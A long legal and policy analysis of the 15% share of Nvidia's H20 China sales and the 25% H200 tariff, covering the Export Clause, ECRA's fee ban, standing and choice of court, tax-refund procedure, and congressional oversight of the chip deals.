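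*Trafigura* is the most recent important application of the test. The company exported about 50 million barrels of American crude oil between 2014 and 2017 and paid a federal charge of eight or nine cents a barrel, a total of $4,215,924 according to EY (2022). The money went into a fund that pays for cleaning up oil spills. The government compared the charge to an insurance premium, because exporters who caused a spill could recover some of their cleanup costs from the fund, and those who shipped more oil created more risk and paid more.

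Judge Ho first asked whether the charge depended on the quantity or value of the exports, which would make it more likely to be a tax. It did, since the company paid for every barrel. He then asked whether the payment fairly matched a service to the exporter. Ho thought a true fee resembled the price of entering a museum or using a toll road, but the oil fund also paid for pollution research, university grants and environmental damage assessments, which benefit the public in general. He concluded that the charge was a tax and that Trafigura should get its money back, without deciding whether the insurance comparison was sound. He also wrote that courts should apply "heightened scrutiny" to charges that the government calls user fees for exports, instead of the deference judges usually give to taxes.

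His opinion is weaker authority than *U.S. Shoe*. One of the other two judges agreed only with the result. The third, Judge Graves, would have sent the case back for a closer look at the facts, according to the Texas Lawbook. The Department of Justice (2022) told Congress that it disagreed with parts of the ruling and would keep defending the oil charge in other circuits.

The chip charges would fail even a much more generous version of this legal test. The tariff is $5,000 on a chip with a customs value of $20,000 and $2,500 on a $10,000 chip, though both may go through the same laboratory testing. An independent laboratory does that testing, so the government does not supply the main service. The tariff rate is also 200 times that of the harbour tax. The Congressional Research Service says the administration does not appear to have called the tariff a user fee. Erik Jensen, a law professor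 who has studied the history of the clause, told Fortune that he could not see how the 15% share could qualify as a user fee either.

A flat fee equal to BIS's cost of reviewing an application would pass the test, but ECRA prohibits such fees. Under the Export Clause, Congress could repeal that ban and let BIS recover its costs, but it could not let BIS take a percentage of the sale.

### When exportation begins

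Because the tariff is not a user fee, the government has to show that it is not a tax on exports. Its simplest argument is that Nvidia owes the money when the chips enter the country, before any export begins. *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904) gives this argument some support. A company had made "filled" cheese, in which other fats replaced the milk fat, under a contract to export it. The Supreme Court held that the company's export plans did not exempt it from the federal manufacturing tax that every other maker of filled cheese had to pay.

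Opponents would emphasise that last point. The cheese tax was the same wherever the cheese ended up. The duty on Nufarm's farm chemicals did depend on where they went, but it was no higher on chemicals sent to Canada than on those sold at home. The chip tariff, by contrast, usually makes it more expensive to send a chip to China than to keep it in the country. In an example that Columbia law professor Eric Talley gave Fortune, a government taxes all producers equally and then subsidises those who sell at home, which has the same effect as a tax on exports. A 25% tariff that exempts almost all domestic use does this more directly.

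The Congressional Research Service describes two ways the tariff could violate the clause. A court could find that the government taxes these chips "because of their intended exportation". The government would respond that small data centres and other domestic users might also owe the tariff. Or the court could find that the chips are already "in course of exportation" when they reach customs, because they enter the country only for a test that BIS requires on the way to China. Whether domestic users also owe the tariff would then not matter, because under *IBM* even a general tax may not apply to goods in export transit.

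The transit argument could apply too broadly. Companies often import goods into the United States and then re-export them, sometimes after paying duty they cannot recover. If every such shipment were in export transit on arrival, many ordinary customs duties would be unconstitutional, and some importers would have a constitutional right to drawback, which is now a privilege that Congress grants. Judges would hesitate to go that far. Opponents of the chip tariff can propose a narrower rule, under which an import duty becomes an export tax when the government itself requires the detour, refuses drawback and exempts most identical goods that stay in the country. That rule would cover the tariff without threatening ordinary duties, but no court has adopted it.

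### Chips shipped directly from Taiwan

The Export Clause protects only articles "exported from any State". According to Dong, H20 chips were shipped from Taiwan to customers without passing through the United States, which may place the 15% share outside the clause. Some decisions suggest that the clause covers only goods shipped from American soil, but the Supreme Court has not squarely decided the question. A challenger could argue that an American company's sale is an American export wherever the goods ship from, but that argument is hard to reconcile with the words "from any State".

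Routing the H200 through the United States gave the government an import to tax, and therefore a statute to rely on, which fixed the main defect in the 15% share. It also meant that the chips would leave for China from an American state, which brought them much closer to the protection of the Export Clause. The 15% share may not have had this constitutional problem.

The three arguments therefore affect the two charges differently.

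| Argument | 15% share of H20 sales | 25% tariff on H200s |
|---|---|---|
| ECRA bans licence fees | Strong, because Trump described the payment as the price of his permission | Uncertain, because Customs collects the money under another statute |
| Congress did not authorise the charge | Very strong, because ECRA contains no power to tax | Moderate, because Section 232 allows tariffs but may not allow this one |
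| The Constitution bans export taxes | Doubtful, because the chips shipped from Taiwan | Substantial, but it depends on when exportation begins |

A court that ruled against the tariff would probably rely on one of the statutes, since judges usually avoid constitutional questions. Congress could then amend ECRA or Section 232. It could perhaps also pass a tax, like the 15% share, on sales of chips that never enter the United States. If a court held instead that the tariff was an export tax, no ordinary statute could restore it.

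### Why a ban is easier to defend

The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce but forbids it to tax exports, however low the rate. Economists may find this distinction between banning exports and taxing them strange. Talley notes that an export ban has the same effect as an infinitely high tax, so a 15% charge is milder than a complete ban. In 1807 Congress prohibited almost all exports to try to keep the country out of the Napoleonic Wars. The embargo ruined many merchants, but a federal judge in Massachusetts upheld it the next year.

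For chip exports, the Export Clause reverses the usual advantage of a price over a prohibition. Congress could ban every H200 sale to China without violating the clause, but it could not tax chips exported from an American state, even at one dollar each.

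## Who can bring a challenge, and in which court

Nobody appears to have asked a court to strike down either charge on chip sales to China, although the 15% share is probably unlawful and the 25% tariff may be. A federal court can rule on a measure only if someone with standing sues, meaning someone who faces a concrete injury that the measure caused and that a ruling would likely remedy. Nvidia pays the tariff, so it has standing to challenge it, but it has good reasons not to sue. Developers facing a tax on training or a ban on their models would be much more eager to sue. Their main obstacles would be the rules on when and where they may do so.

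### Why Nvidia may prefer to pay

Jacobs's *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips* reports that Nvidia said in January that the tariff "strikes a thoughtful balance that is great for America". The Congressional Research Service points out that a company that won a case against the charge could lose its export licences, because the government might block the sales without the payment.

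Suppose an H200 costs Nvidia $10,000 to make and sells in China for $27,000. After a tariff of $6,750, Nvidia earns $10,250 on each chip. It would earn $17,000 without the tariff, but nothing if BIS cancelled the licences. Even if Nvidia were certain to win a lawsuit against the tariff, suing would be worthwhile only if the company thought its chance of losing the licences was below about 40%.

That risk matters less now that Nvidia has stopped these shipments, as it did in November. The company could seek a refund without endangering current H200 sales, though it would still need BIS to approve any newer chip it wanted to sell in China.

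Nvidia has longer to decide whether to challenge the 15% share. A company that has paid an unlawful demand can generally sue for the money within six years in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the United States. If Nvidia made a payment in late 2025, it could sue to recover it until late 2031, well after the present administration leaves office. If it has paid nothing, it could refuse to pay and leave the government to sue, as the dairy company did in *Wilts United Dairies*.

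### The shareholder lawsuits

On 14 January 2026, the day Trump signed the tariff proclamation, two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware. They alleged unlawful agreements with the White House and the Commerce Department and possible conflicts of interest, according to *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China* (Montgomery, 2026). They relied on ECRA's fee ban, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they asked for company records, not an order cancelling the arrangement. No outcome had been reported by early December.

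Delaware lets shareholders inspect some records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Recent amendments make it harder to obtain anything beyond a defined set of documents, as Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery interprets Senate Bill 21’s amended books and records* explains. A Disney shareholder lost a bid to inspect records about the company's opposition to a Florida law. In an opinion excerpted on The Volokh Conspiracy, the judge treated that opposition as a business decision that gave no reason to suspect mismanagement.

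Nvidia could make the same argument about paying for access to China. The shareholders would reply that directors may not make unlawful deals, but ECRA's ban restricts what the government may charge, so a company that pays an unlawful fee has not necessarily broken the law. The records could still help a later plaintiff if they showed what officials demanded in return for the H20 licences.

In March 2026, Intel shareholder Richard Paisner sued over the company's sale of a 10% stake to the government, naming Intel's chief executive, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the Commerce Department as defendants (Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* (2026)). The department moved the case from a Delaware court to a federal court in April (Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026)). Paisner calls the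 deal "extortionary". A ruling on that claim could help show whether a company's consent makes a payment lawful when officials have applied pressure, but it would not decide anything about chip licences.

The newer suits against Nvidia concern what it told investors, and the plaintiffs could win them all without affecting either charge. At least four suits over alleged misstatements connected with export controls and chip smuggling were pending in San Francisco in early December (The Straits Times' *Lawyers suing Nvidia seize ‘gold mine’ in Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*). One seeks damages for people who bought shares between October 2025 and November 2026 (The Korea Times' *Nvidia and Jensen Huang face shareholder lawsuit alleging investors were misled* (2026)).

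In June, the judge in a Houston chip-smuggling prosecution withdrew his demand that the Justice Department produce internal records on the China deal (Bloomberg Government's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026)). The case had briefly seemed likely to reveal more about the deal.

### Competitors, customers and states

Dong argues that many others could challenge the charges. They include Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, sellers of AI servers, cloud companies with Chinese customers, and American AI developers whose Chinese rivals gain computing power. They also include American chip buyers, companies such as Apple that compete for TSMC's production capacity, and trade associations on behalf of their members. The licences would harm these businesses no matter who received the money. Dong links this harm to the charges by citing Trump's statements, which suggest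 that he would not have allowed the sales without payment.

Chinese chip buyers and American states would be the ones hurt by the cost of the charges. In *General Motors v. Tracy* (1997), the Supreme Court let a customer challenge a tax on its suppliers. Dong doubts Chinese companies would bring such a challenge, since they would rather pay more than risk losing the chips.

An American cloud company that received its Nvidia order three months late would first have to prove that the government issued the licences because it expected payment. Trump's statements are good evidence of this. The company would then have to show that Chinese orders took up production capacity or memory chips that would otherwise have been used for its order. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge the approval of California's vehicle emission rules, even though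 the rules applied to carmakers, because selling fewer petrol cars would predictably reduce fuel sales. The cloud company could make a similar economic argument about chips in short supply.

However, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argued that scarce memory would limit the number of licences, because exporters must certify that American buyers will not face a shortage (Bloomberg Government's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026)). Scarcity makes the company's injury more plausible, but if BIS enforces the certification requirement, the sales most likely to cause that injury should not happen. The company would need records linking its own delay to chips for China. Its claim for an order against future sales has weakened since Nvidia stopped shipping those chips.

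The last step is the hardest, because if a court struck down the tariff and left the licences in place, Nvidia could sell H200s in China more cheaply, and the cloud company might wait even longer. The cloud company would have to persuade a court to cancel the licences too, and BIS could then reissue them without a charge. That possibility alone might not defeat standing, because the Supreme Court held in *FEC v. Akins* (1998) that a plaintiff may challenge a decision based on a legal error even if the agency could lawfully make the same decision later. But BIS's licensing rule does not mention the tariff, so the company would first have to prove that the two were parts of a single bargain.

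California's claim would be simpler. A tariff reduces Nvidia's profit, and the state taxes part of that profit. If Nvidia paid $600 million in tariffs, could not pass on the cost, and made 10% of its sales in California, the state's 8.84% corporate tax would raise about $5.3 million less. A ruling against the tariff would restore that tax revenue without cancelling a licence.

The Supreme Court accepted a loss of tax revenue as an injury in *Wyoming v. Oklahoma* (1992). Oklahoma had required certain power plants to burn some local coal, so they bought less from Wyoming, which taxed each ton mined there. California's loss would be less direct because it would depend on Nvidia's total profit. In *Florida v. Mellon*, the Court rejected as speculative Florida's claim that the federal estate tax would reduce its revenue by driving property out of the state. In *United States v. Texas* (2023),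 it warned that federal policies often affect state budgets indirectly, and that claims based on such effects are harder to sustain.

The government would also argue that California gains from the arrangement as a whole, because Nvidia earns more by selling chips and paying the tariff than by selling none. California could answer that it objects only to the tariff, but it would then have to show that the sales would continue without the tariff, and Nvidia cannot be sure that they would.

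### Reviewing decisions by BIS

Someone with standing still needs a legal basis for the suit. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, people harmed by a federal agency's decision can normally ask a court to rule on whether it was unlawful or arbitrary. The Export Control Reform Act excludes most Bureau of Industry and Security decisions from this review, so a plaintiff usually has to show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear statutory command.

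In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese spinning mill challenged the Commerce Department's 2020 restrictions on exports to it. The department had accused the mill of using forced labour in Xinjiang, which the mill denied. The mill argued that the part of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) requiring the department to list dangerous foreign parties mentions threats such as weapons and terrorism, not human rights. Judge Katsas, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, answered that another part lets the department take any necessary action "not otherwise prohibited by law". The court concluded that the mill was unlikely to win because nothing clearly prohibited the listing.

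Katsas explained that the error must be "so extreme that one may view it as jurisdictional or nearly so", so an ordinary misreading of a statute is not enough. Courts also give officials extra deference on foreign policy and national security. The Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view of such claims in *NRC v. Texas* (2025), a case about a licence to store nuclear waste.

Opponents of the 15% share can point to a specific prohibition, the fee ban, which the mill could not do. The department's general power to take other necessary actions does not cover actions that another law forbids. The ban applies less clearly to the tariff. The cloud company would also have trouble suing on the ground that BIS ignored its own condition about shortages, because Katsas doubted that this kind of claim covers violations of an agency's regulations.

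Challengers can also bring constitutional claims. Dong argues that courts can hear such claims against the chip charges despite ECRA, relying on *Webster v. Doe* (1988). In that case, the CIA had dismissed an employee after he told the agency that he was gay. The Supreme Court held that he could not challenge his dismissal under the statute, because it left such decisions to the director's judgement. But he could pursue his constitutional claims, because Congress had not clearly excluded them.

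A plaintiff cannot turn every statutory violation into a constitutional claim, though. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), opponents of closing a naval shipyard in Philadelphia argued that the President had violated the Constitution by exceeding his statutory powers. The Court rejected that argument and distinguished the 1952 case in which President Truman seized steel mills without claiming statutory authority. The 15% share has no published statutory basis, so it resembles the steel seizure more than the tariff does. The Export Clause claim avoids the problem in *Dalton* because the clause is part of the Constitution.

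### The trade court and tariff refunds

Challenges to tariffs belong in the Court of International Trade in New York, and appeals go to the Federal Circuit. Companies cannot avoid the trade court by raising a constitutional argument. *U.S. Shoe* began there even though it concerned the Export Clause. In *Learning Resources*, the Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of one importer's case because it had started in a federal district court. The Court decided the issue in a companion case from the trade court.

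Under these rules, the cloud company might have to bring two cases to challenge the chip arrangement, because it needs rulings on both the tariff and the export licence. The trade court can rule on the tariff, but an ordinary federal trial court is the more natural place to contest the licence.

*Learning Resources* did not explain how the government should refund the tariffs. After the decision, FedEx and other companies sued in the trade court, with FedEx seeking its payments back with interest (Ekonomist's *Gümrük vergisi krizi yargıya taşındı*). In March 2026 Judge Richard Eaton ordered Customs to exclude the unlawful tariffs when it finalised duties, including for importers who had not sued. Customs estimated that refunds could total about $166 billion and opened an online refund system in April, starting mainly with recent shipments.

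Customs usually finalises the duty on a shipment about 314 days after it arrives, and the importer then has 180 days to file a protest. The duty on an H200 that entered in July 2026 would normally be finalised in May 2027. Importers challenging a tariff's basic legality can often sue without a protest, but they must do so within two years of when the claim arises. These deadlines mean Nvidia cannot wait for the next administration before challenging the tariff, although it can with the 15% share. Any refund would go to the importer, so a Chinese customer that had paid a higher price to cover the tariff would have to recover the money from Nvidia.

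States can use the trade court when they import goods themselves. In August 2026, 25 states challenged new tariffs on goods from 60 trading partners, according to Xinhua's *25 U.S. states sue Trump administration over Section 301 tariffs* (2026). They also seek refunds of the duties they paid (China Daily, *States sue federal govt over new tariffs, seek refunds*, 2026).

A state would struggle to do the same with the chip tariff, because the proclamation exempts chips for the public sector. Its other exemptions cover most American importers, so few importers still pay the tariff and could argue that it is really aimed at exports.

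Many more importers could challenge the government's use of Section 232 for semiconductors if it imposes the broader tariff that Lutnick has described, which would exempt companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). These importers would have no reason to argue about chips that enter the country only on their way to China.

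### Taxes: pay first, then sue

A developer that owes a federal compute levy clearly has standing, but it usually has to pay before it can sue. The Anti-Injunction Act bars most lawsuits to stop the government from assessing or collecting a tax. After paying, the developer must ask the IRS for a refund and wait until the IRS refuses or six months pass. It can then sue in a federal trial court or the Court of Federal Claims.

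In *Flora v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court required a taxpayer to pay the whole disputed amount before suing for a refund, which would be a serious burden with a $1 billion bill. The burden is lighter when a court can divide the tax by transaction. A company subject to a token tax might be able to pay the tax on one customer's purchases and sue to recover it, although the government could counterclaim for the rest.

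A tax that stops training might never reach a court, because a developer that cancels a run owes nothing and has no refund to claim. Under a levy of $1,000 per 10^20 operations with the first 10^26 operations exempt, a developer could create a test case by exceeding the exemption by 10^20 operations and paying $1,000. But the computing for that run would cost about $100 million at the prices in the earlier example.

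Courts allow some earlier suits. In *Enochs v. Williams Packing* (1962), the Supreme Court held that a taxpayer can sue before paying if the government clearly could not win and the taxpayer would suffer irreparable harm. A developer relying on the press-tax argument would probably fail the first condition because that argument is unsettled. In *CIC Services v. IRS* (2021), the Court let a company challenge a tax reporting rule in advance, even though the government could enforce the rule with a tax penalty. Before it owed any levy, a developer might likewise be able to contest a duty to report its training runs.

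When a developer can sue also depends on what the statute calls the charge, even though judges usually look past labels. In *NFIB*, the Supreme Court held that the Anti-Injunction Act did not apply to the health insurance payment because Congress had called it a penalty, and then upheld the payment as a tax under the Constitution. If Congress called a compute levy a penalty, developers could probably challenge it sooner without gaining a stronger argument against it.

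Most challengers to state taxes must use state courts and tax tribunals under the Tax Injunction Act, as long as the state offers a "plain, speedy and efficient" remedy. This is a low standard. In *Rosewell v. LaSalle National Bank* (1981), the Supreme Court accepted an Illinois procedure under which property owners paid first and typically waited two years for a refund without interest. The companies seeking refunds of Maryland's advertising tax for 2022 have already waited more than two years.

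### Challenging a model restriction before enforcement

A developer can often challenge a direct restriction without paying anything or breaking the law. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court let a campaign group challenge an Ohio law against false election statements because the group intended to make statements that the law arguably covered and faced a credible threat of enforcement. A developer with a model ready for release could show the same intent and threat if the law required a licence it did not have. xAI brought this kind of suit in Colorado and Minnesota.

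A licensing law can be even easier to challenge in advance. In *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), a newspaper objected to an ordinance that gave a mayor broad discretion over permits for newspaper racks on public property. The Court let the newspaper sue without first applying for a permit, because a publisher might censor itself for fear of being refused. A developer could use this case against a vague licensing requirement for model releases if the court accepted that releasing a model is closely connected with speech.

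A state could make an early challenge much harder by leaving enforcement to private lawsuits. Texas did this with its 2021 abortion law, and in *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* the Supreme Court let clinics sue only a few licensing officials before the law was enforced against them. If a law on AI models gave officials no role in enforcement, a developer might have to wait for a private person to sue it before it could challenge the law.

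Developers must also decide how much of the law to attack. To have a whole law struck down, a plaintiff normally has to show that it has no valid applications. The test is less demanding in free-speech cases, where the plaintiff must show that the invalid applications are substantial compared with the valid ones. *Moody* requires courts to consider the law's full range of applications before deciding.

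A chatbot company challenging the 90-day testing rule from the earlier example would have to address weather models and fraud detectors as well as chatbots, unless it argued only that the rule is invalid for its own product. Other developers might then need to bring their own cases, because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal courts probably may not issue injunctions broader than necessary to protect the plaintiffs. A class action could cover more companies.

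The usual routes for each kind of measure are as follows.

| Measure | Likely plaintiff | Court | Timing | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% share of chip sales | Nvidia or AMD; possibly a competitor or chip buyer | Federal trial court, or Court of Federal Claims for a refund | After a demand or licence; six years for a refund | Order against the charge, or a refund |
| 25% chip tariff | Importer; possibly a state | Court of International Trade | Usually within two years | Order against the tariff and a refund |
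| Federal compute levy | Taxpayer | Federal trial court or Court of Federal Claims | After payment and a refund claim | Refund |
| State compute levy | Taxpayer | State court or tax tribunal | Often after payment | Refund |
| Direct model restriction | Developer; sometimes users | Federal or state court | Before enforcement, if the threat is credible | Injunction, often only for the plaintiff |

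## What Congress and its agencies do when nobody sues

As long as nobody challenges the charges on chip sales to China in court, Congress is the main outside check on them. Members can ask officials for their legal reasoning, committees can question witnesses and publish licence records, and the two chambers together can change the statutes or withhold money. Members generally cannot sue on their own behalf. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court dismissed a case in which six members claimed that a new presidential veto power had weakened their votes.

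Congress's actions now could still influence a later case. Courts sometimes treat its long silence as acceptance of a president's practice, as the Supreme Court did in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), a dispute over claims against Iran. The Congressional Research Service observes that if nobody with standing sues, Congress's response may determine in practice whether the executive can make such arrangements. A letter from a few members makes it harder for the government to claim that nobody objected, though it is not an act of Congress.

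### Letters from the minority

Republicans control both chambers until January 2027, so the Democrats who object to the charges have mostly written letters, which officials can normally ignore without penalty.

In July 2025, before anyone had announced a payment, five senior Senate Democrats complained to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that he was using export controls as a bargaining chip with China (Hampton Roads Messenger's *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration's AI Chip Sales to China*). After Trump announced the 15% share in August, Senate Democrats urged him by letter to reconsider.

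On 11 September, fifteen House Democrats told Trump in a letter that both the Export Clause and the fee ban in ECRA prohibited the 15% share (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, 2025). They asked for an immediate briefing on its legal basis. They also argued that if the chips endangered national security, no percentage of the sales could justify selling them.

ECRA gives the minority party a stronger right to information than an ordinary letter does. The Commerce Department must give licence records to a committee with jurisdiction over export controls if the committee's chair or ranking member (its senior minority-party member) asks for them. Representative Gregory Meeks, ranking member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, relied on ECRA in December 2025, according to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*. He and Senator Elizabeth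 Warren asked for every application to sell H200s to Chinese companies, and for details of each approval within 48 hours (Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025)).

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress but cannot demand documents, published a legal analysis of the tariff in March 2026. The analysis noted that the Commerce Department's report on semiconductor imports, on which the tariff depends, did not appear to be public. Section 232 requires the department to publish such reports but sets no deadline. Congress had the same problem during Trump's first term with a report on imported cars, and in December 2019 it passed a law ordering publication within 30 days. The administration refused, citing executive privilege, and the report came out only in July 2021, under President Biden.

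When Senator Chris Coons questioned him at a hearing on 22 April 2026, Lutnick said that the Commerce Department had licensed H200s for China but that none had gone there because Beijing had not allowed the sale. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in March that the company had the approvals it needed from both governments, so on 5 May Coons asked Lutnick how many chips the department had licensed and how many had been shipped (Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (2026)). Coons did not ask about the 25%. The licence records that a House committee released six months later support Lutnick on shipments, since they marked the approved chips as not yet shipped in May.

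On 12 November 2026, Representative Richard Neal and Senator Ron Wyden wrote to Lutnick that the tariff was an "ostensible attempt to mask an unconstitutional export tax" (Common Dreams' *Top Democrats Launch Congressional Probe Into Trump-Nvidia 'Scheme'*). They also asked whether $26 million in contributions had influenced the approval of the sales. Nvidia had promised $25 million for Trump's White House ballroom, and another $1 million went to his inaugural fund. Nvidia says its support for the country is independent of its business interests, and Mint notes that nothing so far establishes a link between the contributions and the approval.

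Neal and Wyden cannot yet compel anyone to answer. They told Lutnick to preserve the records of the Section 232 investigation, the licence applications and the department's communications with Nvidia, and cited laws that punish destroying such material with up to 20 years in prison (IBTimes UK's *Democrats Probe Whether Nvidia's $26M in Contributions to Trump's Projects Influenced Approval*). The demand matters because in January they will take over the two committees that write tax and tariff law.

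### The release of licence records

ECRA keeps the contents of licence applications confidential. A congressional committee that obtains them may publish them only if the full committee determines that withholding them is "contrary to the national interest". The House Foreign Affairs Committee made that finding on 19 November 2026, according to RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), and its Republican chair, Brian Mast, released records on the chips companies had asked to sell to China.

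Mast was acting against an administration of his own party. US officials are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, smuggled Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The same committee did something similar in 2021, although RedState calls the latest release unprecedented. In 2021 the committee's Democratic majority voted to grant a request from its senior Republican, Michael McCaul (Malay Mail's *Huawei, SMIC received billions worth of US tech over six months* (2021)). The 2021 records covered 301 licences, worth almost $103 billion, for sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. BIS objected that "an arbitrary snapshot in time" could misrepresent its decisions (BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*). The objection has some merit for the 2026 records too, because many of the approved chips may never reach China.

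The 2026 records are more useful for judging BIS than for judging the tariff. They show which buyers BIS approved, and the committee pointed out that every application had described the risk of diversion as low. But BIS's licence files cannot show how much Customs collected or what value it assigned to each chip.

### What Huang and Teter told the committees

A committee can issue a subpoena (an order to testify or hand over documents), but the majority controls that power. Nvidia's Huang agreed to an interview, and on 1 December the chairs and ranking members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House committee on China questioned him under oath for nearly 12 hours behind closed doors (WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026)). They released the transcript three days later.

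Huang testified that Trump first asked him for 50% of the proceeds from H200 sales, that he offered 15%, and that they settled on 25% (Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). They must have agreed on that rate before Trump announced it, and so before the Commerce Department reported on semiconductor imports. The testimony is the best public evidence so far that Nvidia negotiated the tariff rate as well as the terms of its licences.

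Huang's account helps opponents argue that the tariff is a fee "in connection with" a licence. The government can answer that presidents often consult companies before setting a tariff, and that a court should judge the proclamation by what it does. His account also has gaps, since he said "I do not recall" 138 times, according to WKNO's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times when questioned* (2026). He denied that the ballroom donation had anything to do with the approval.

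Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, answered questions under oath the next day. In Meeks's account of the testimony, Teter had objected to the earlier share of H20 sales as illegal, and the tariff was a way around his objection (Shilov (2026), in *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*). Meeks said in a written statement that Teter had warned Nvidia there was "no legal or constitutional way" simply to hand over profits, and that the administration then "concocted a workaround" (The New Republic's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*).

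This is one member's summary of a closed interview, and no transcript appears to be public. Nvidia described new security safeguards in a statement after the interview, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia's export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). Neither Nvidia nor the administration appears to have responded to what Meeks said about the tariff.

Nvidia's public position in August 2025 makes his account more plausible. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said then that the company already had licences and did not have to pay the 15% until she saw "a true regulatory document" (NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Can't Pay US 15% Unless Trump's Plan Formalised, Says CFO*). But a company that believed the share was lawful might also have wanted something in writing.

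Even if Meeks is right, the tariff may still be lawful. When a lawyer says that one way of collecting money is illegal, officials may properly look for another way that a statute allows. Teter's opinion would not bind a judge, and his reported warning concerned a direct payment. His testimony would hurt the government more if it showed that officials had chosen Section 232 without any real concern about imports.

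### Control of the money

The executive may spend only what Congress has appropriated. Tariff revenue goes into the Treasury, so collecting 25% on H200s does not by itself give Trump anything to spend. The commerce secretary could have spent the 15% share on the Commerce Department's work if the government had treated it as a gift to the department, because federal law puts such gifts in a separate fund for that purpose. The switch to a tariff therefore removed one threat to Congress's control of spending, whatever its other legal defects.

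Congress can also attach conditions to an agency's budget. It could forbid BIS to spend any money on processing licences for H200 sales to China, which would prevent new sales and the tariffs on them. A narrower condition could bar Customs from spending money to collect the tariff on chips about to leave the country, though importers might still owe the money later. These conditions usually last for one fiscal year, and the President has to sign the bill containing them. If he refuses and neither side gives way, part of the government can shut down, so members may hesitate to risk a shutdown over a charge that affects only a few companies.

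If a committee asked, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, could investigate how much the tariff has raised, how Customs values the chips, and whether Nvidia or AMD ever paid any of the 15%. ECRA does not let the Commerce Department withhold licence information from GAO. GAO can publish its findings and its view of the law, but it cannot cancel a tariff or order a refund. It can also struggle to get documents from the White House. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed its suit for records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force, ruling that the head of GAO lacked standing.

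### The AI Overwatch Act

Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act, H.R. 6875, in December 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would generally prohibit licences to sell certain chips to China and other "countries of concern" unless Congress approved each one by joint resolution. As introduced, it covered chips at least as capable as the H20 (Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025)).

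Mast compares H.R. 6875 to the review of foreign arms sales that Congress has carried out since 1976 (House Foreign Affairs Committee). But an arms sale goes ahead unless Congress passes a resolution against it, which the President can veto. Congress has never stopped a sale that way, and in 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Under the bill, a chip sale would need a vote in its favour to go ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service.

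The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 21 January 2026. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, opposed it. Mast replied that Sacks could advise Trump to sell H200s to China if he wanted, but added, "I advise the opposite" (Roll Call (2026)). Supporters of a milder measure, which would have made chip companies serve American buyers before foreign ones, had already failed to get it into the annual defence bill. Nvidia opposed that measure.

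H.R. 6875 addresses the chip sales but would not settle whether the government may charge for them. Even if Congress approved a licence, the tariff on the chips would still be open to the same legal objections. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could act more directly by stating in Section 232 or ECRA whether the executive may make such arrangements, or by deciding how far officials may consider revenue when they rule on a licence. Section 232 already gives Congress a special procedure for cancelling a president's measure, but it applies only to oil.

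### What has changed, and what January could change

Oversight has so far revealed much about the charges but has not changed them. The tariff and the licensing rule remain in force. The House letter of September 2025 raised the legal objections to the 15% share three months before Trump announced a charge that he would collect as a tariff, but there is no public evidence that the letter influenced the new design. If Meeks's account is accurate, Nvidia's lawyer had more influence on it. Nvidia had announced the halt in H200 shipments two days before the licence records were released, so the release did not cause the halt.

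Policy on smuggling has changed more. In November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), the Commerce Department restricted sales to Megaspeed and closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent Nvidia computing power in other countries. Nvidia said it would hire a chief compliance officer and require customers to use software that tracks its chips. Congressional pressure probably contributed to these steps, but so did press reports and a criminal investigation. None of the steps affects the 25%.

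Mast and John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, have urged Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year (KSL's *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall*). H.R. 6875 will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends. Lutnick is due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, when senators could ask him who proposed the tariff and why.

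Democrats will take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, which will give them the committees' subpoena power. Meeks, who is in line to chair the Foreign Affairs Committee, plans public hearings with Nvidia executives, board members and officials including Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Neal and Wyden will be able to demand the records they told Lutnick to keep.

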